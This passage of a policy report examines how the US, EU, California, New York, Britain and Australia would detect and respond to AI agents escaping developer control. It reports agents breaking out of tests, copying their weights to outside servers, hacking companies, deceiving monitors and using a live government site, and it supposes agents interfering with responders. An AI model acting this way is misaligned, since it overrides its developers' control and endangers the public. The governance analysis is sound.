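Another weakness is that the 15-day deadline for reports would be far too slow for an escape, when officials need to call cloud companies within hours. The bill also does not explicitly require companies to test their switches before an emergency. The department could add a shorter deadline for an initial warning and a requirement for regular tests to its rules, and OpenAI's failure in September would be a good reason to do so.

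The switch is much less useful if a model's weights have been copied. The secretary can issue orders only to a covered company, normally the developer, which cannot turn off someone else's machine. A cloud company that unknowingly rented servers to an escaped agent would probably not be covered, because it would not be offering that model to anyone. In the hour-by-hour example earlier, the government could have ordered the developer to stop its test, which was already over, but the bill would not have helped it reach either cloud provider. A power to order American cloud companies to suspend machines running an escaped model would be more useful to add than a larger fine.

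Open-weight models are even harder to control. The bill probably doesn't cover a developer that only publishes weights for download. The department could change the definitions, but when doing so it must consider how companies make weights available. Even a rule that covered every such developer would not bring copies on other people's computers under control. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that experts had questioned whether trying to turn off all AI systems was viable. Many open-weight models are already available, and most cybersecurity professionals see using AI against rogue AI as the only solution.

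Lieu responds that the immediate danger comes from "advanced closed-weight models", which he told CNBC in August were already carrying out unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The models known to have escaped from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on systems those companies controlled, so he is right that a kill switch would cover the most pressing cases. He also compares the switch to product recalls and the emergency stops on factory machines, and argues that brakes let a car go faster.

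That answer holds for now but may not for long, since OpenAI expects open-source models to catch up soon. The switch would still be worth having then, even though some models would not have one, and Congress would be mistaken only if it relied on the switch alone.

### The case for using existing powers

Some people think the government does not need new emergency powers. The Center for American Progress' *The White House* (2024), which predates all of these bills, listed powers a president could use on AI without waiting for Congress. They include the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production and gather information from companies, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions during a declared emergency. The paper offered these as ideas for discussion rather than a finished programme.

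The best evidence for this view is a letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could have access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, and a new law could hardly have produced a faster result.

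But the episode also shows the risks of an improvised power. The government did not publish the directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic described the concern as a narrow method of bypassing safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Members of both parties asked the department which criteria and standards of evidence it had used, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and reported doubts about its legality. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, after 18 days.

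Lieu takes the episode as proof that Congress should act, because the government had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. He is right about thresholds, but a bill that defined "loss of control" too broadly would not help much.

Existing powers are also poorly suited to loss of control. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and the June order was about misuse by customers. The order may not have let the government stop an internal test run by American staff, like the one in which the July escape began. The economic emergency law requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, so it is an awkward basis for acting against an American company's own model. The Defense Production Act is more promising for getting information from companies than for stopping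 their work.

In many emergencies the legal basis would hardly matter, because the developer would want to stop its agents and would welcome help. It would matter most if executives insisted on continuing, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario. A company that believed it was in a race might then go to court, and the government would be relying on an untested reading of a trade law while the model kept running. Clear legislation would also protect companies from the government. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would require a report to Congress on each order and provide for an appeal and court review.

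### The federal government's level of planning

The US government is at the second of the four levels of planning. The AI Action Plan calls for incident response to cover AI, but the voluntary testing agreements and the September accord do not create an emergency procedure or a legal duty to report an escape. The federal government therefore ranks below China, although the June order shows that it can act quickly when it wants to. California and New York have gone further than the federal government by passing their own reporting laws.

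The president could reach the third level without Congress by telling CISA and CAISI to write a procedure that names the official who takes the first call, lists the events that require a call, and identifies the existing power the government would use in each case. To reach the fourth, the government would have to make the procedure specific to loss of control and rehearse it with developers and cloud companies. A reliable duty to report, and to obey a shutdown order, needs legislation. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which may help. But bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and persuade a president who has called the danger a hoax to sign them.

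## Incident-reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to tell the government that its AI agents have escaped. The nearest equivalents are laws in California and New York and the rules of the European Union (EU), which apply to any company that offers general-purpose AI there. Developers already have to report serious incidents to California and the EU, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws generally require a developer to report a loss of control only after it has injured someone, when the best chances to contain it may have passed. The EU can expect earlier reports, but mainly from companies that have accepted a voluntary code.

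### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The definition does not mention loss of control, though the Act's preamble refers to "unintended issues of control" and to models that copy themselves, but only as risks to consider.

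The details are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission asked independent experts to write. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines it broadly enough to cover any model that people cannot reliably shut down. The two shortest reporting deadlines, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline applies whether someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself, even if nobody is hurt.

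The Code is voluntary, however, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so signatories have some freedom to decide what counts.

California's law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is binding and more precise. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

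- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

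Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model evades its developer's control. Read literally, the law would not require a report on an escaped model that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

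Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline provides limited early warning because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. An escaped model that was about to hurt someone for the first time would qualify only if it had deceived its developer. The 24-hour report must go to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", so the developer has to work out whom to contact during the emergency.

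New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, uses essentially the same four categories, including the requirement that a loss of control has caused death or injury. The main difference is its shorter reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in the final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 had covered the escape of a model's weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text dropped this earlier trigger, and the law is now closer to California's. Illinois has passed a similar law, also with a 72-hour deadline, that takes effect at the start of 2027.

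| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident; under the Code this includes a serious cybersecurity breach | A critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes under the Act's definition; not for a breach under the Code | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Yes, with the same exception |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
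| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

### An escaped copy that has hurt nobody

The earlier hour-by-hour example is a good test of these rules. In it, a developer discovered at 05:00 on a Saturday that its model's weights might have left the company. Suppose investigators then confirm that the agent copied itself to outside servers. Suppose also that nobody has been hurt and all three laws are in force.

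In California the developer would not have to report anything. The weights have left its systems and it has lost control of a copy of the model, but state law requires a report of either kind of incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would not have to report anything in New York either.

That changes if the agent hid the transfer from the company's monitors. Such deception can be reportable even if it injures no one, so the developer might have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York. But the developer would first have to conclude that the deception showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. Its lawyers could take more than 72 hours to debate that, especially if the copy had done nothing since the transfer.

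In the EU, the Act alone probably would not require a report, because the copying has not yet caused any of the listed harms. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. A developer that had signed the Code should report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Even then, it could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model that it was still testing.

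| What the developer knows | EU, if it signed the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied itself out; nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| It also deceived the company's monitors, which shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The copy injures someone | The first report should already be in | 15 days, or 24 hours if more injuries are imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if more injuries are imminent |

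The ordinary reporting deadlines are all too late for the emergency in the example, in which ministers had to decide by 02:00 on Sunday whether to close a cloud region. If the reporting period began at 05:00 on Saturday, New York's 72 hours would end on Tuesday morning, the EU's five days on Thursday, and California's 15 days on the Sunday two weeks after the ministers' deadline. A responsible company would report much sooner, but the legal duty matters most for a company that would prefer to wait.

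### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but California did not require a report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold because the agents had not physically hurt anyone. By the end of November, Fischer and Presta had not found an escape that clearly met the state laws' definition of a reportable incident.

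The EU's response also started late. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting, these requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

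The AI Office may not have been entitled to a report in the first place. Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that even the July incident was reportable. The dispute matters because the best-known escapes so far happened during training and testing. If the Act covers only models already on the market, the AI Office will have to rely on the companies it supervises to report the most relevant incidents voluntarily.

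Voluntary reporting has been uneven. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic did better when one of its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that nobody processed the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

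The visa forms did no harm, so they would fall far below the reporting threshold in California or New York. But other developers would want to know that a model had moved from a practice exercise to a live government website and either missed or disregarded the difference. Hoefer argues that incident reports would make AI's harms easier to deal with by giving everyone the same facts. The White House seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since its AI task force has put a defence official in charge of designing a federal reporting process.

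GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies their agents had breached. It recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements that would encourage companies to report early and candidly. Such arrangements would also suit the federal FRONTIER Act, which includes penalties related to near misses.

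These changes would still miss some cases. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, are more worried about a June demonstration at the University of Toronto than about the Hugging Face break-in. The Toronto researchers showed that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. If such a worm got loose, there might be no frontier developer to report it. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and it places no duty on someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

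### What officials can do with a report

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three authorities. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. If a developer fails to comply, the Office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are designed to regulate a market, so withdrawing a model would stop the company from selling it but would not contain an escaped copy. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, through which it could learn of incidents that a developer had not disclosed. It has not published an emergency procedure for loss of control.

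Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review the reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't require anyone to act on them. The attorney general can sue to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

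The form would be of little use in searching for a copy of an AI agent. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to list the accounts the agent used, explain how to recognise the copy, or give a phone number for someone who can answer questions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's reports must contain the same four items.

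SB 53 has some better provisions that have received less attention. Members of the public can file reports too, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state without knowing whose agents had broken in, although the Office may choose not to review such a report. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials could use these summaries to identify companies of concern before anything went wrong. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer might therefore be free to report an escape that the company was not legally required to disclose.

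New York put the new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already receives notices of cyberattacks from banks within 72 hours. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes the office's job as administering the RAISE Act, enforcing parts of it against large developers and approving federal rules as an alternative standard for reports. The state's attorney general will enforce other parts. The Act does not give either of them the power to shut down a model.

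These systems have made very little information public so far. Neither the AI Office nor California appears to have published an incident report of its own in 2026. Annual summaries are due from January 2027 in California, where the figures will be anonymous and combined, and from 2028 in New York. If developers correctly judged that no escape met California's definition of an incident, the state's first summary could contain almost nothing, despite dozens of escapes in the year it covers.

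### California's proposals of 18 November

The July break-in led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California (2026)), which cites AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols, "at times independently and at times collectively". The order brought together a small group of experts to recommend changes to the state's laws.

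The results appeared two months later in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are proposals, and none of them is law:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
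- They would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The verified protocols may be the most valuable provision in an emergency. Requiring someone to check the off switch beforehand would address the failure OpenAI had in September. A state shutdown order could also be unusually effective in California, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But once a copy had escaped, the order would have the same limit as the federal proposals.

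The governor's announcement does not define an emergency or name the official who would declare one. Bureau of AI adds that a shutdown order is only a "paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on the systems that depend on the model. A hospital that uses a Californian model for its records would want notice before the order took effect. The state's Office of Emergency Services advised on the recommendations and would be a natural choice to plan for such effects.

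Newsom's proposals are weaker than SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, says the governor should have signed it. Newsom leaves office in January, so he will not put his recommendations into law himself. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

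### Whether reporting is enough

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, criticises all of these laws on the grounds that "reporting is not response". It argues that governments have playbooks for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure but almost nothing comparable for AI. California, New York and the EU can require a company to report an incident, but the United States has no federal plan for how officials should respond to one.

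Supporters of reporting laws reply that officials cannot respond to incidents they have not heard about. California's legislators gave this reason in SB 53, finding that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. On this view, the law is a first step, and it is unfair to criticise it for being incomplete. The report accepts that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

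The events of July 2026 support both sides. By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and some OpenAI staff had known for weeks that agents were reaching the internet. If OpenAI had been required to report unexplained internet access, an office holding both reports might have connected them several days before the companies did. An off switch or emergency power could not have saved those days, because nobody would have known where to use it.

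But the office would have needed someone to compare the two reports, enough expertise to see the connection, and the phone number of someone at OpenAI who could stop the tests. The three laws provide for none of these. Even a report filed immediately would have made no difference in July if it had then waited in a queue for review.

The Future Society is therefore right about what is missing, though its slogan may give the existing laws too much credit, because they are not yet very good at reporting either. California's law would not have required a report of the July break-in, so even a perfect response team in Sacramento would have learned about it from the news. Changing what triggers a report is probably the more urgent repair, and also the cheaper one. Legislators could delete the words about death and injury from the loss of control category and ask for a short first notice within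 hours, with the details to follow. They would get some false alarms, but a few unnecessary phone calls are much less disruptive than an unnecessary shutdown.

### Three laws at the third level

The EU and California are at the third of the four levels of planning because each imposes a legal duty to report AI incidents. New York will join them on 1 January. The EU and California rank above the US federal government and alongside China, which has broader emergency powers. China's AI incident guidelines, however, do not mention loss of control.

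The rating is generous to all three, since the duties are mostly to report to the government. The EU has the better trigger, at least for companies that signed the Code. California comes closer to requiring a contingency plan. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that includes how it will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But the company writes the plan itself and does not have to include a rehearsal.

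None of the three jurisdictions is at the fourth level, and no public record shows their authorities rehearsing a response to a report of an escaped model. New York's office may find it easiest to start, because it is new and can write its own rules. It could ask developers to include a round-the-clock contact and the accounts an escaped agent has used in the reports they already have to file. It could then call one of those contacts on a Saturday night to check that someone answers.

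## The United Kingdom and Australia

Britain and Australia have not passed AI incident-reporting laws like California's. Both governments intend to handle a serious AI incident through the general crisis systems they use for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Officials use these systems every year and know how to work together within them. But neither government has publicly said who would lead the response to an escaped model or published a plan for one.

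### How Britain handles an emergency

The UK Government's *Little Amber Book* describes three tiers of response. Local services deal with the event on the ground. If it needs national help, a lead government department takes charge, normally the one that handles the subject day to day. For the most serious emergencies, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

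According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), the lead department must identify serious risks in its area and make sure that response and recovery plans exist well before an emergency. A COBR Directorate, formed in 2025, runs the system as a whole.

Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended this arrangement before a House of Lords committee on 16 July 2026. She said a separate emergency agency would have to prepare for everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge" (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office director, added that his department had shared responsibility with the lead departments since the Covid-19 pandemic. Eagle said the Cabinet Office led on catastrophic risks that spread from one sector to another.

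Her argument is persuasive for a subject like drinking water, where one department has dealt with the same companies for years. It is harder to apply to an escaped AI agent, which could disrupt hospitals, payments and electricity at once. Each of those has its own department, but ministers have not said which department would be responsible for finding and stopping the agent. The obvious candidate is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which makes AI policy and oversees the AI Security Institute.

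It is also unclear when COBR would meet. Guidance from GCS, the government's communication service, sets out three levels of emergency response based on severity and scope. COBR typically does not meet at the lowest level, which covers limited or local emergencies. A model's escape might not reach even that level if it had harmed nobody, although the first few hours after the escape would be the best time to find the model.

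### AI in the National Risk Register

British planners work from a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK Government published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The register contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how departments assess acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods or terrorist attacks, for the register. The responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. It estimates likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for attacks, because malicious threats change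 faster.

The government treats AI as a chronic risk instead. Chronic risks are long-term problems, such as climate change, that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses them separately, in an analysis that covers 26 of them. This category suits passive loss of control, in which people gradually become dependent on AI, but not an agent breaking out of a test, which would be as sudden as any event in the register.

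The government has partly allowed for this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen the acute ones. The guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. According to Defence Online (2026), the seven risks added this year include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. Planning for these would help hospitals and water companies keep running during an AI emergency, but it would not make anyone responsible for stopping the AI.

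Doubt about the likelihood of loss of control is a weak reason to leave it out of the register. The lowest likelihood band covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance, and the register already includes nuclear miscalculation between other countries, whose likelihood must be very hard to estimate. A department could write a scenario for a recoverable escape without taking a view on human extinction.

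### What ministers told Parliament

Members of both Houses of Parliament have pressed ministers on loss of control of AI since October 2025, when the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (quoted by the House of Lords Library). Two written questions of 20 February 2026 were directly about preparedness.

The Cabinet Office was asked whether the next risk register would include loss of control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, did not commit to including them, and the July edition continued to classify AI as a chronic risk. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also disclosed that DSIT has its own AI risk register, which does include such scenarios.

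The other question asked DSIT what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that many experts take the possibility seriously. According to Parallel Parliament, he then described the AI Security Institute's research and the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. He said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps, but he did not name a mechanism for coordinating departments.

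DSIT's scenarios are a real step, since planning usually starts with scenarios, but Jarvis did not say what they contained or who would act on them. The government may also have a classified plan. If so, Narayan could have acknowledged it in his answer without revealing its contents.

Eagle appeared before the Lords committee in July, on the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. When a peer asked her about cyber risks made worse by AI, she said the government was dealing with "the Anthropic AI threat" through the AI Security Institute. She and Hargreaves mostly recommended basic precautions for businesses, such as firewalls and software updates, which was sensible advice about cyberattacks in general.

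### The AI Security Institute's research and its lack of authority

The institute studies whether models are gaining abilities that would help them evade human control, and how prone they are to act against their developers' intentions. It has warned that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A peer quoted this warning to ministers in January (Westminster Brief). In June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute has also helped run crisis exercises.

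This work would make the institute a very useful adviser in an emergency, but the institute cannot order anyone to act. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government itself lacked the powers it would need to step in during an emergency, and that Britain was relying largely on companies' voluntary promises.

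If an American developer's escaped model were found running on rented machines in a data centre near London, the institute's researchers might recognise it and explain how it behaves. The operator would probably switch the machines off if officials asked, but it might want proof first, or hesitate because a hospital was using the same equipment.

Ministers could then turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an emergency is happening or about to happen. These regulations can be very broad, so the think tank's conclusion may be slightly too strong. However, the event has to threaten serious damage, for instance to human welfare or national security. Government lawyers would have to decide whether a model that had done nothing so far met that test, and the operator would have to wait for their decision.

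The institute also needs to hear about incidents. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked how it received systematic information about incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. Narayan's reply, also on Parallel Parliament, referred to its work with leading developers on measuring what models can do. This work helps the institute understand a model before release, but a hospital or power company might be the first to notice a model misbehaving after release.

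### The proposed shutdown power

Some parliamentarians tried to fill these gaps by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly reported that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power to shut down AI systems and data centres, with support from the campaign group Control AI. The Commons debated the proposal on 16 June, a month before the Hugging Face disclosure. The text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

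Under the amendment, ministers could make regulations allowing the secretary of state to order a shutdown in an AI emergency. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer system, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The secretary would explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Operators could go to the High Court to challenge action taken to enforce the data centres' duties.

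The British amendment would let ministers give orders directly to data centres, a large advantage over the American AI Kill Switch Act, which applies only to developers. Unlike the American bill, it would also require rehearsals.

However, its definition of an emergency covers only AI systems that have been available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It might therefore exclude an unreleased model that had escaped from a test and was hiding on rented machines, even if the model was attacking the power grid. The models that escaped in July were in a test, so the definition might miss the best-known kind of case. Another amendment would have required the national team that receives cyber incident reports to send the institute technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours.

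After the summer's escapes, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar shutdown powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net". Neither proposal appears to have become law. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that the powers were necessary but that Britain also had to reduce its dependence on foreign technology companies. Civo would benefit from that change, but he is right that the power is limited, since a British minister cannot order a data centre in Virginia to close.

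### Australia's list of hazards

The Australian system is easier for outsiders to understand. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* defines a crisis as an event that needs an immediate government response outside normal arrangements. A crisis may be "natural, human-induced or technology-caused", so an AI emergency could qualify.

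The framework lists hazards and names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official for each. For a cyber incident, the cyber security minister leads, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates and officials follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The National Coordination Mechanism can bring together the governments, companies and other organisations that need to act. State and territory governments keep their own role in responding to crises, with federal support.

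AI does not have its own entry on the list. When there is no clearly identified hazard, the prime minister's department works with the National Emergency Management Agency and other relevant agencies. This fallback makes sense for unforeseen emergencies, but less so for one the government has already foreseen, because officials would have to settle who was in charge during the emergency.

*Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025, says the government is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and that existing frameworks will continue to guide its response to major ones. The government also promises to consider how the crisis framework deals with harm from AI, so that roles and responsibilities stay clear, but the chapter sets no deadline for this. The chapter refers to "new and unknown threats" and to the prospect of artificial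 general intelligence, but does not mention loss of control.

The plan also created an Australian AI Safety Institute to test models, monitor risks and advise regulators. Like its British counterpart, it mainly provides expertise. The institute distinguishes "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and how developers build it, from "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system. An agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory and broke into an Australian company would involve both. The institute released its first publication in August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), it is a commissioned study of the risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact.

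### The argument for an Australian AI crisis plan

Grundy and Sadler, the campaigners who praised China's planning, want the Australian government to add AI to the list of hazards, name a leader and write a dedicated plan. They fear that officials would otherwise treat an AI emergency as a cyber incident. In Open Forum, they point out that the framework defines a cyber incident by its effect on the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without affecting any of these. They say the same of a model that copies itself and evades its operator, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

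They are right about the weapon but only partly right about the escape. A model has to run on somebody's computers, and breaking into them is a cyber incident by any definition. Some of OpenAI's escaped agents affected Australian government websites, and the cyber plan would have been a reasonable place to start. The definition fits much less well if an agent rents a server with money it has earned or stolen, because the server would work as its owner intended and officials might see nothing to report.

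Grundy and Sadler's worry about leadership may also be a little overstated. Home Affairs already leads on national security policy for AI and coordinates the response to cyber incidents, so it might end up in charge either way. They also note a gap that is more serious: AI developers, safety researchers and data centre operators mostly don't know Australia's emergency system. They want officials to build relationships with these groups in advance.

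Their plan would list the available measures, such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or isolating the affected systems, and specify who could authorise each. It would also cover the effects on services that depend on the model. Because most of the relevant companies are abroad, it would set up lines of communication with other governments, especially the United States. Finally, they want a review of Australia's critical infrastructure law because it does not treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk, which could leave officials without the power to carry out the plan.

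### Whether a general plan is enough

The strongest argument for a general plan is that people would experience an AI emergency mainly through familiar problems. A hospital needs a generator in a power cut whether a storm or an AI agent caused it, and a shop needs another way to take money when card payments fail. According to the British guide, the country prepares for consequences that many risks share, "regardless of their cause". People also get more practice with general plans than with specialised ones, because some kind of emergency happens every year.

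Specialised plans can also prepare people for the wrong event. Britain's worst-case pandemic scenario before 2020 was based on influenza, but the pandemic that year was caused by a coronavirus. A plan based closely on the events of July 2026 might work just as badly against a different AI model.

But a general plan usually assumes that the cause has finished, or at least that it will not react to the response. A storm does not notice the engineers repairing the power lines. An AI agent might notice them and do something about it. Take a national failure of card payments:

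| Step in the response | After a faulty software update | While an AI agent is still active |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring systems from a backup | Safe once engineers have removed the fault | May give the agent another way in |
| Coordinating by email and phone | Works if the networks do | The agent might read or forge messages |
| Finding expert help | Call the software supplier | Find out whose model it is, then call the developer and cloud companies |
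| Ending the emergency | When payments work again | When investigators are satisfied that no copy is running |

Human enemies also react, and existing systems cope with them partly because governments have written special plans for them. Defenders of general plans can cite this success, but it is weak evidence that general plans are enough. Britain is revising its War Books, the classified plans for a direct threat to the country, which it last updated in 2004. In 2027 it will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades to test its readiness for attacks that combine several methods. Eagle told the Lords committee that the country needs a war book so that "we are not making up as we go along", a reason that applies equally well to an escaped model.

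The general system can therefore keep hospitals open and water running while a short AI plan covers the work it leaves out: finding the agent, deciding which machines to disconnect, and checking that repairs are safe.

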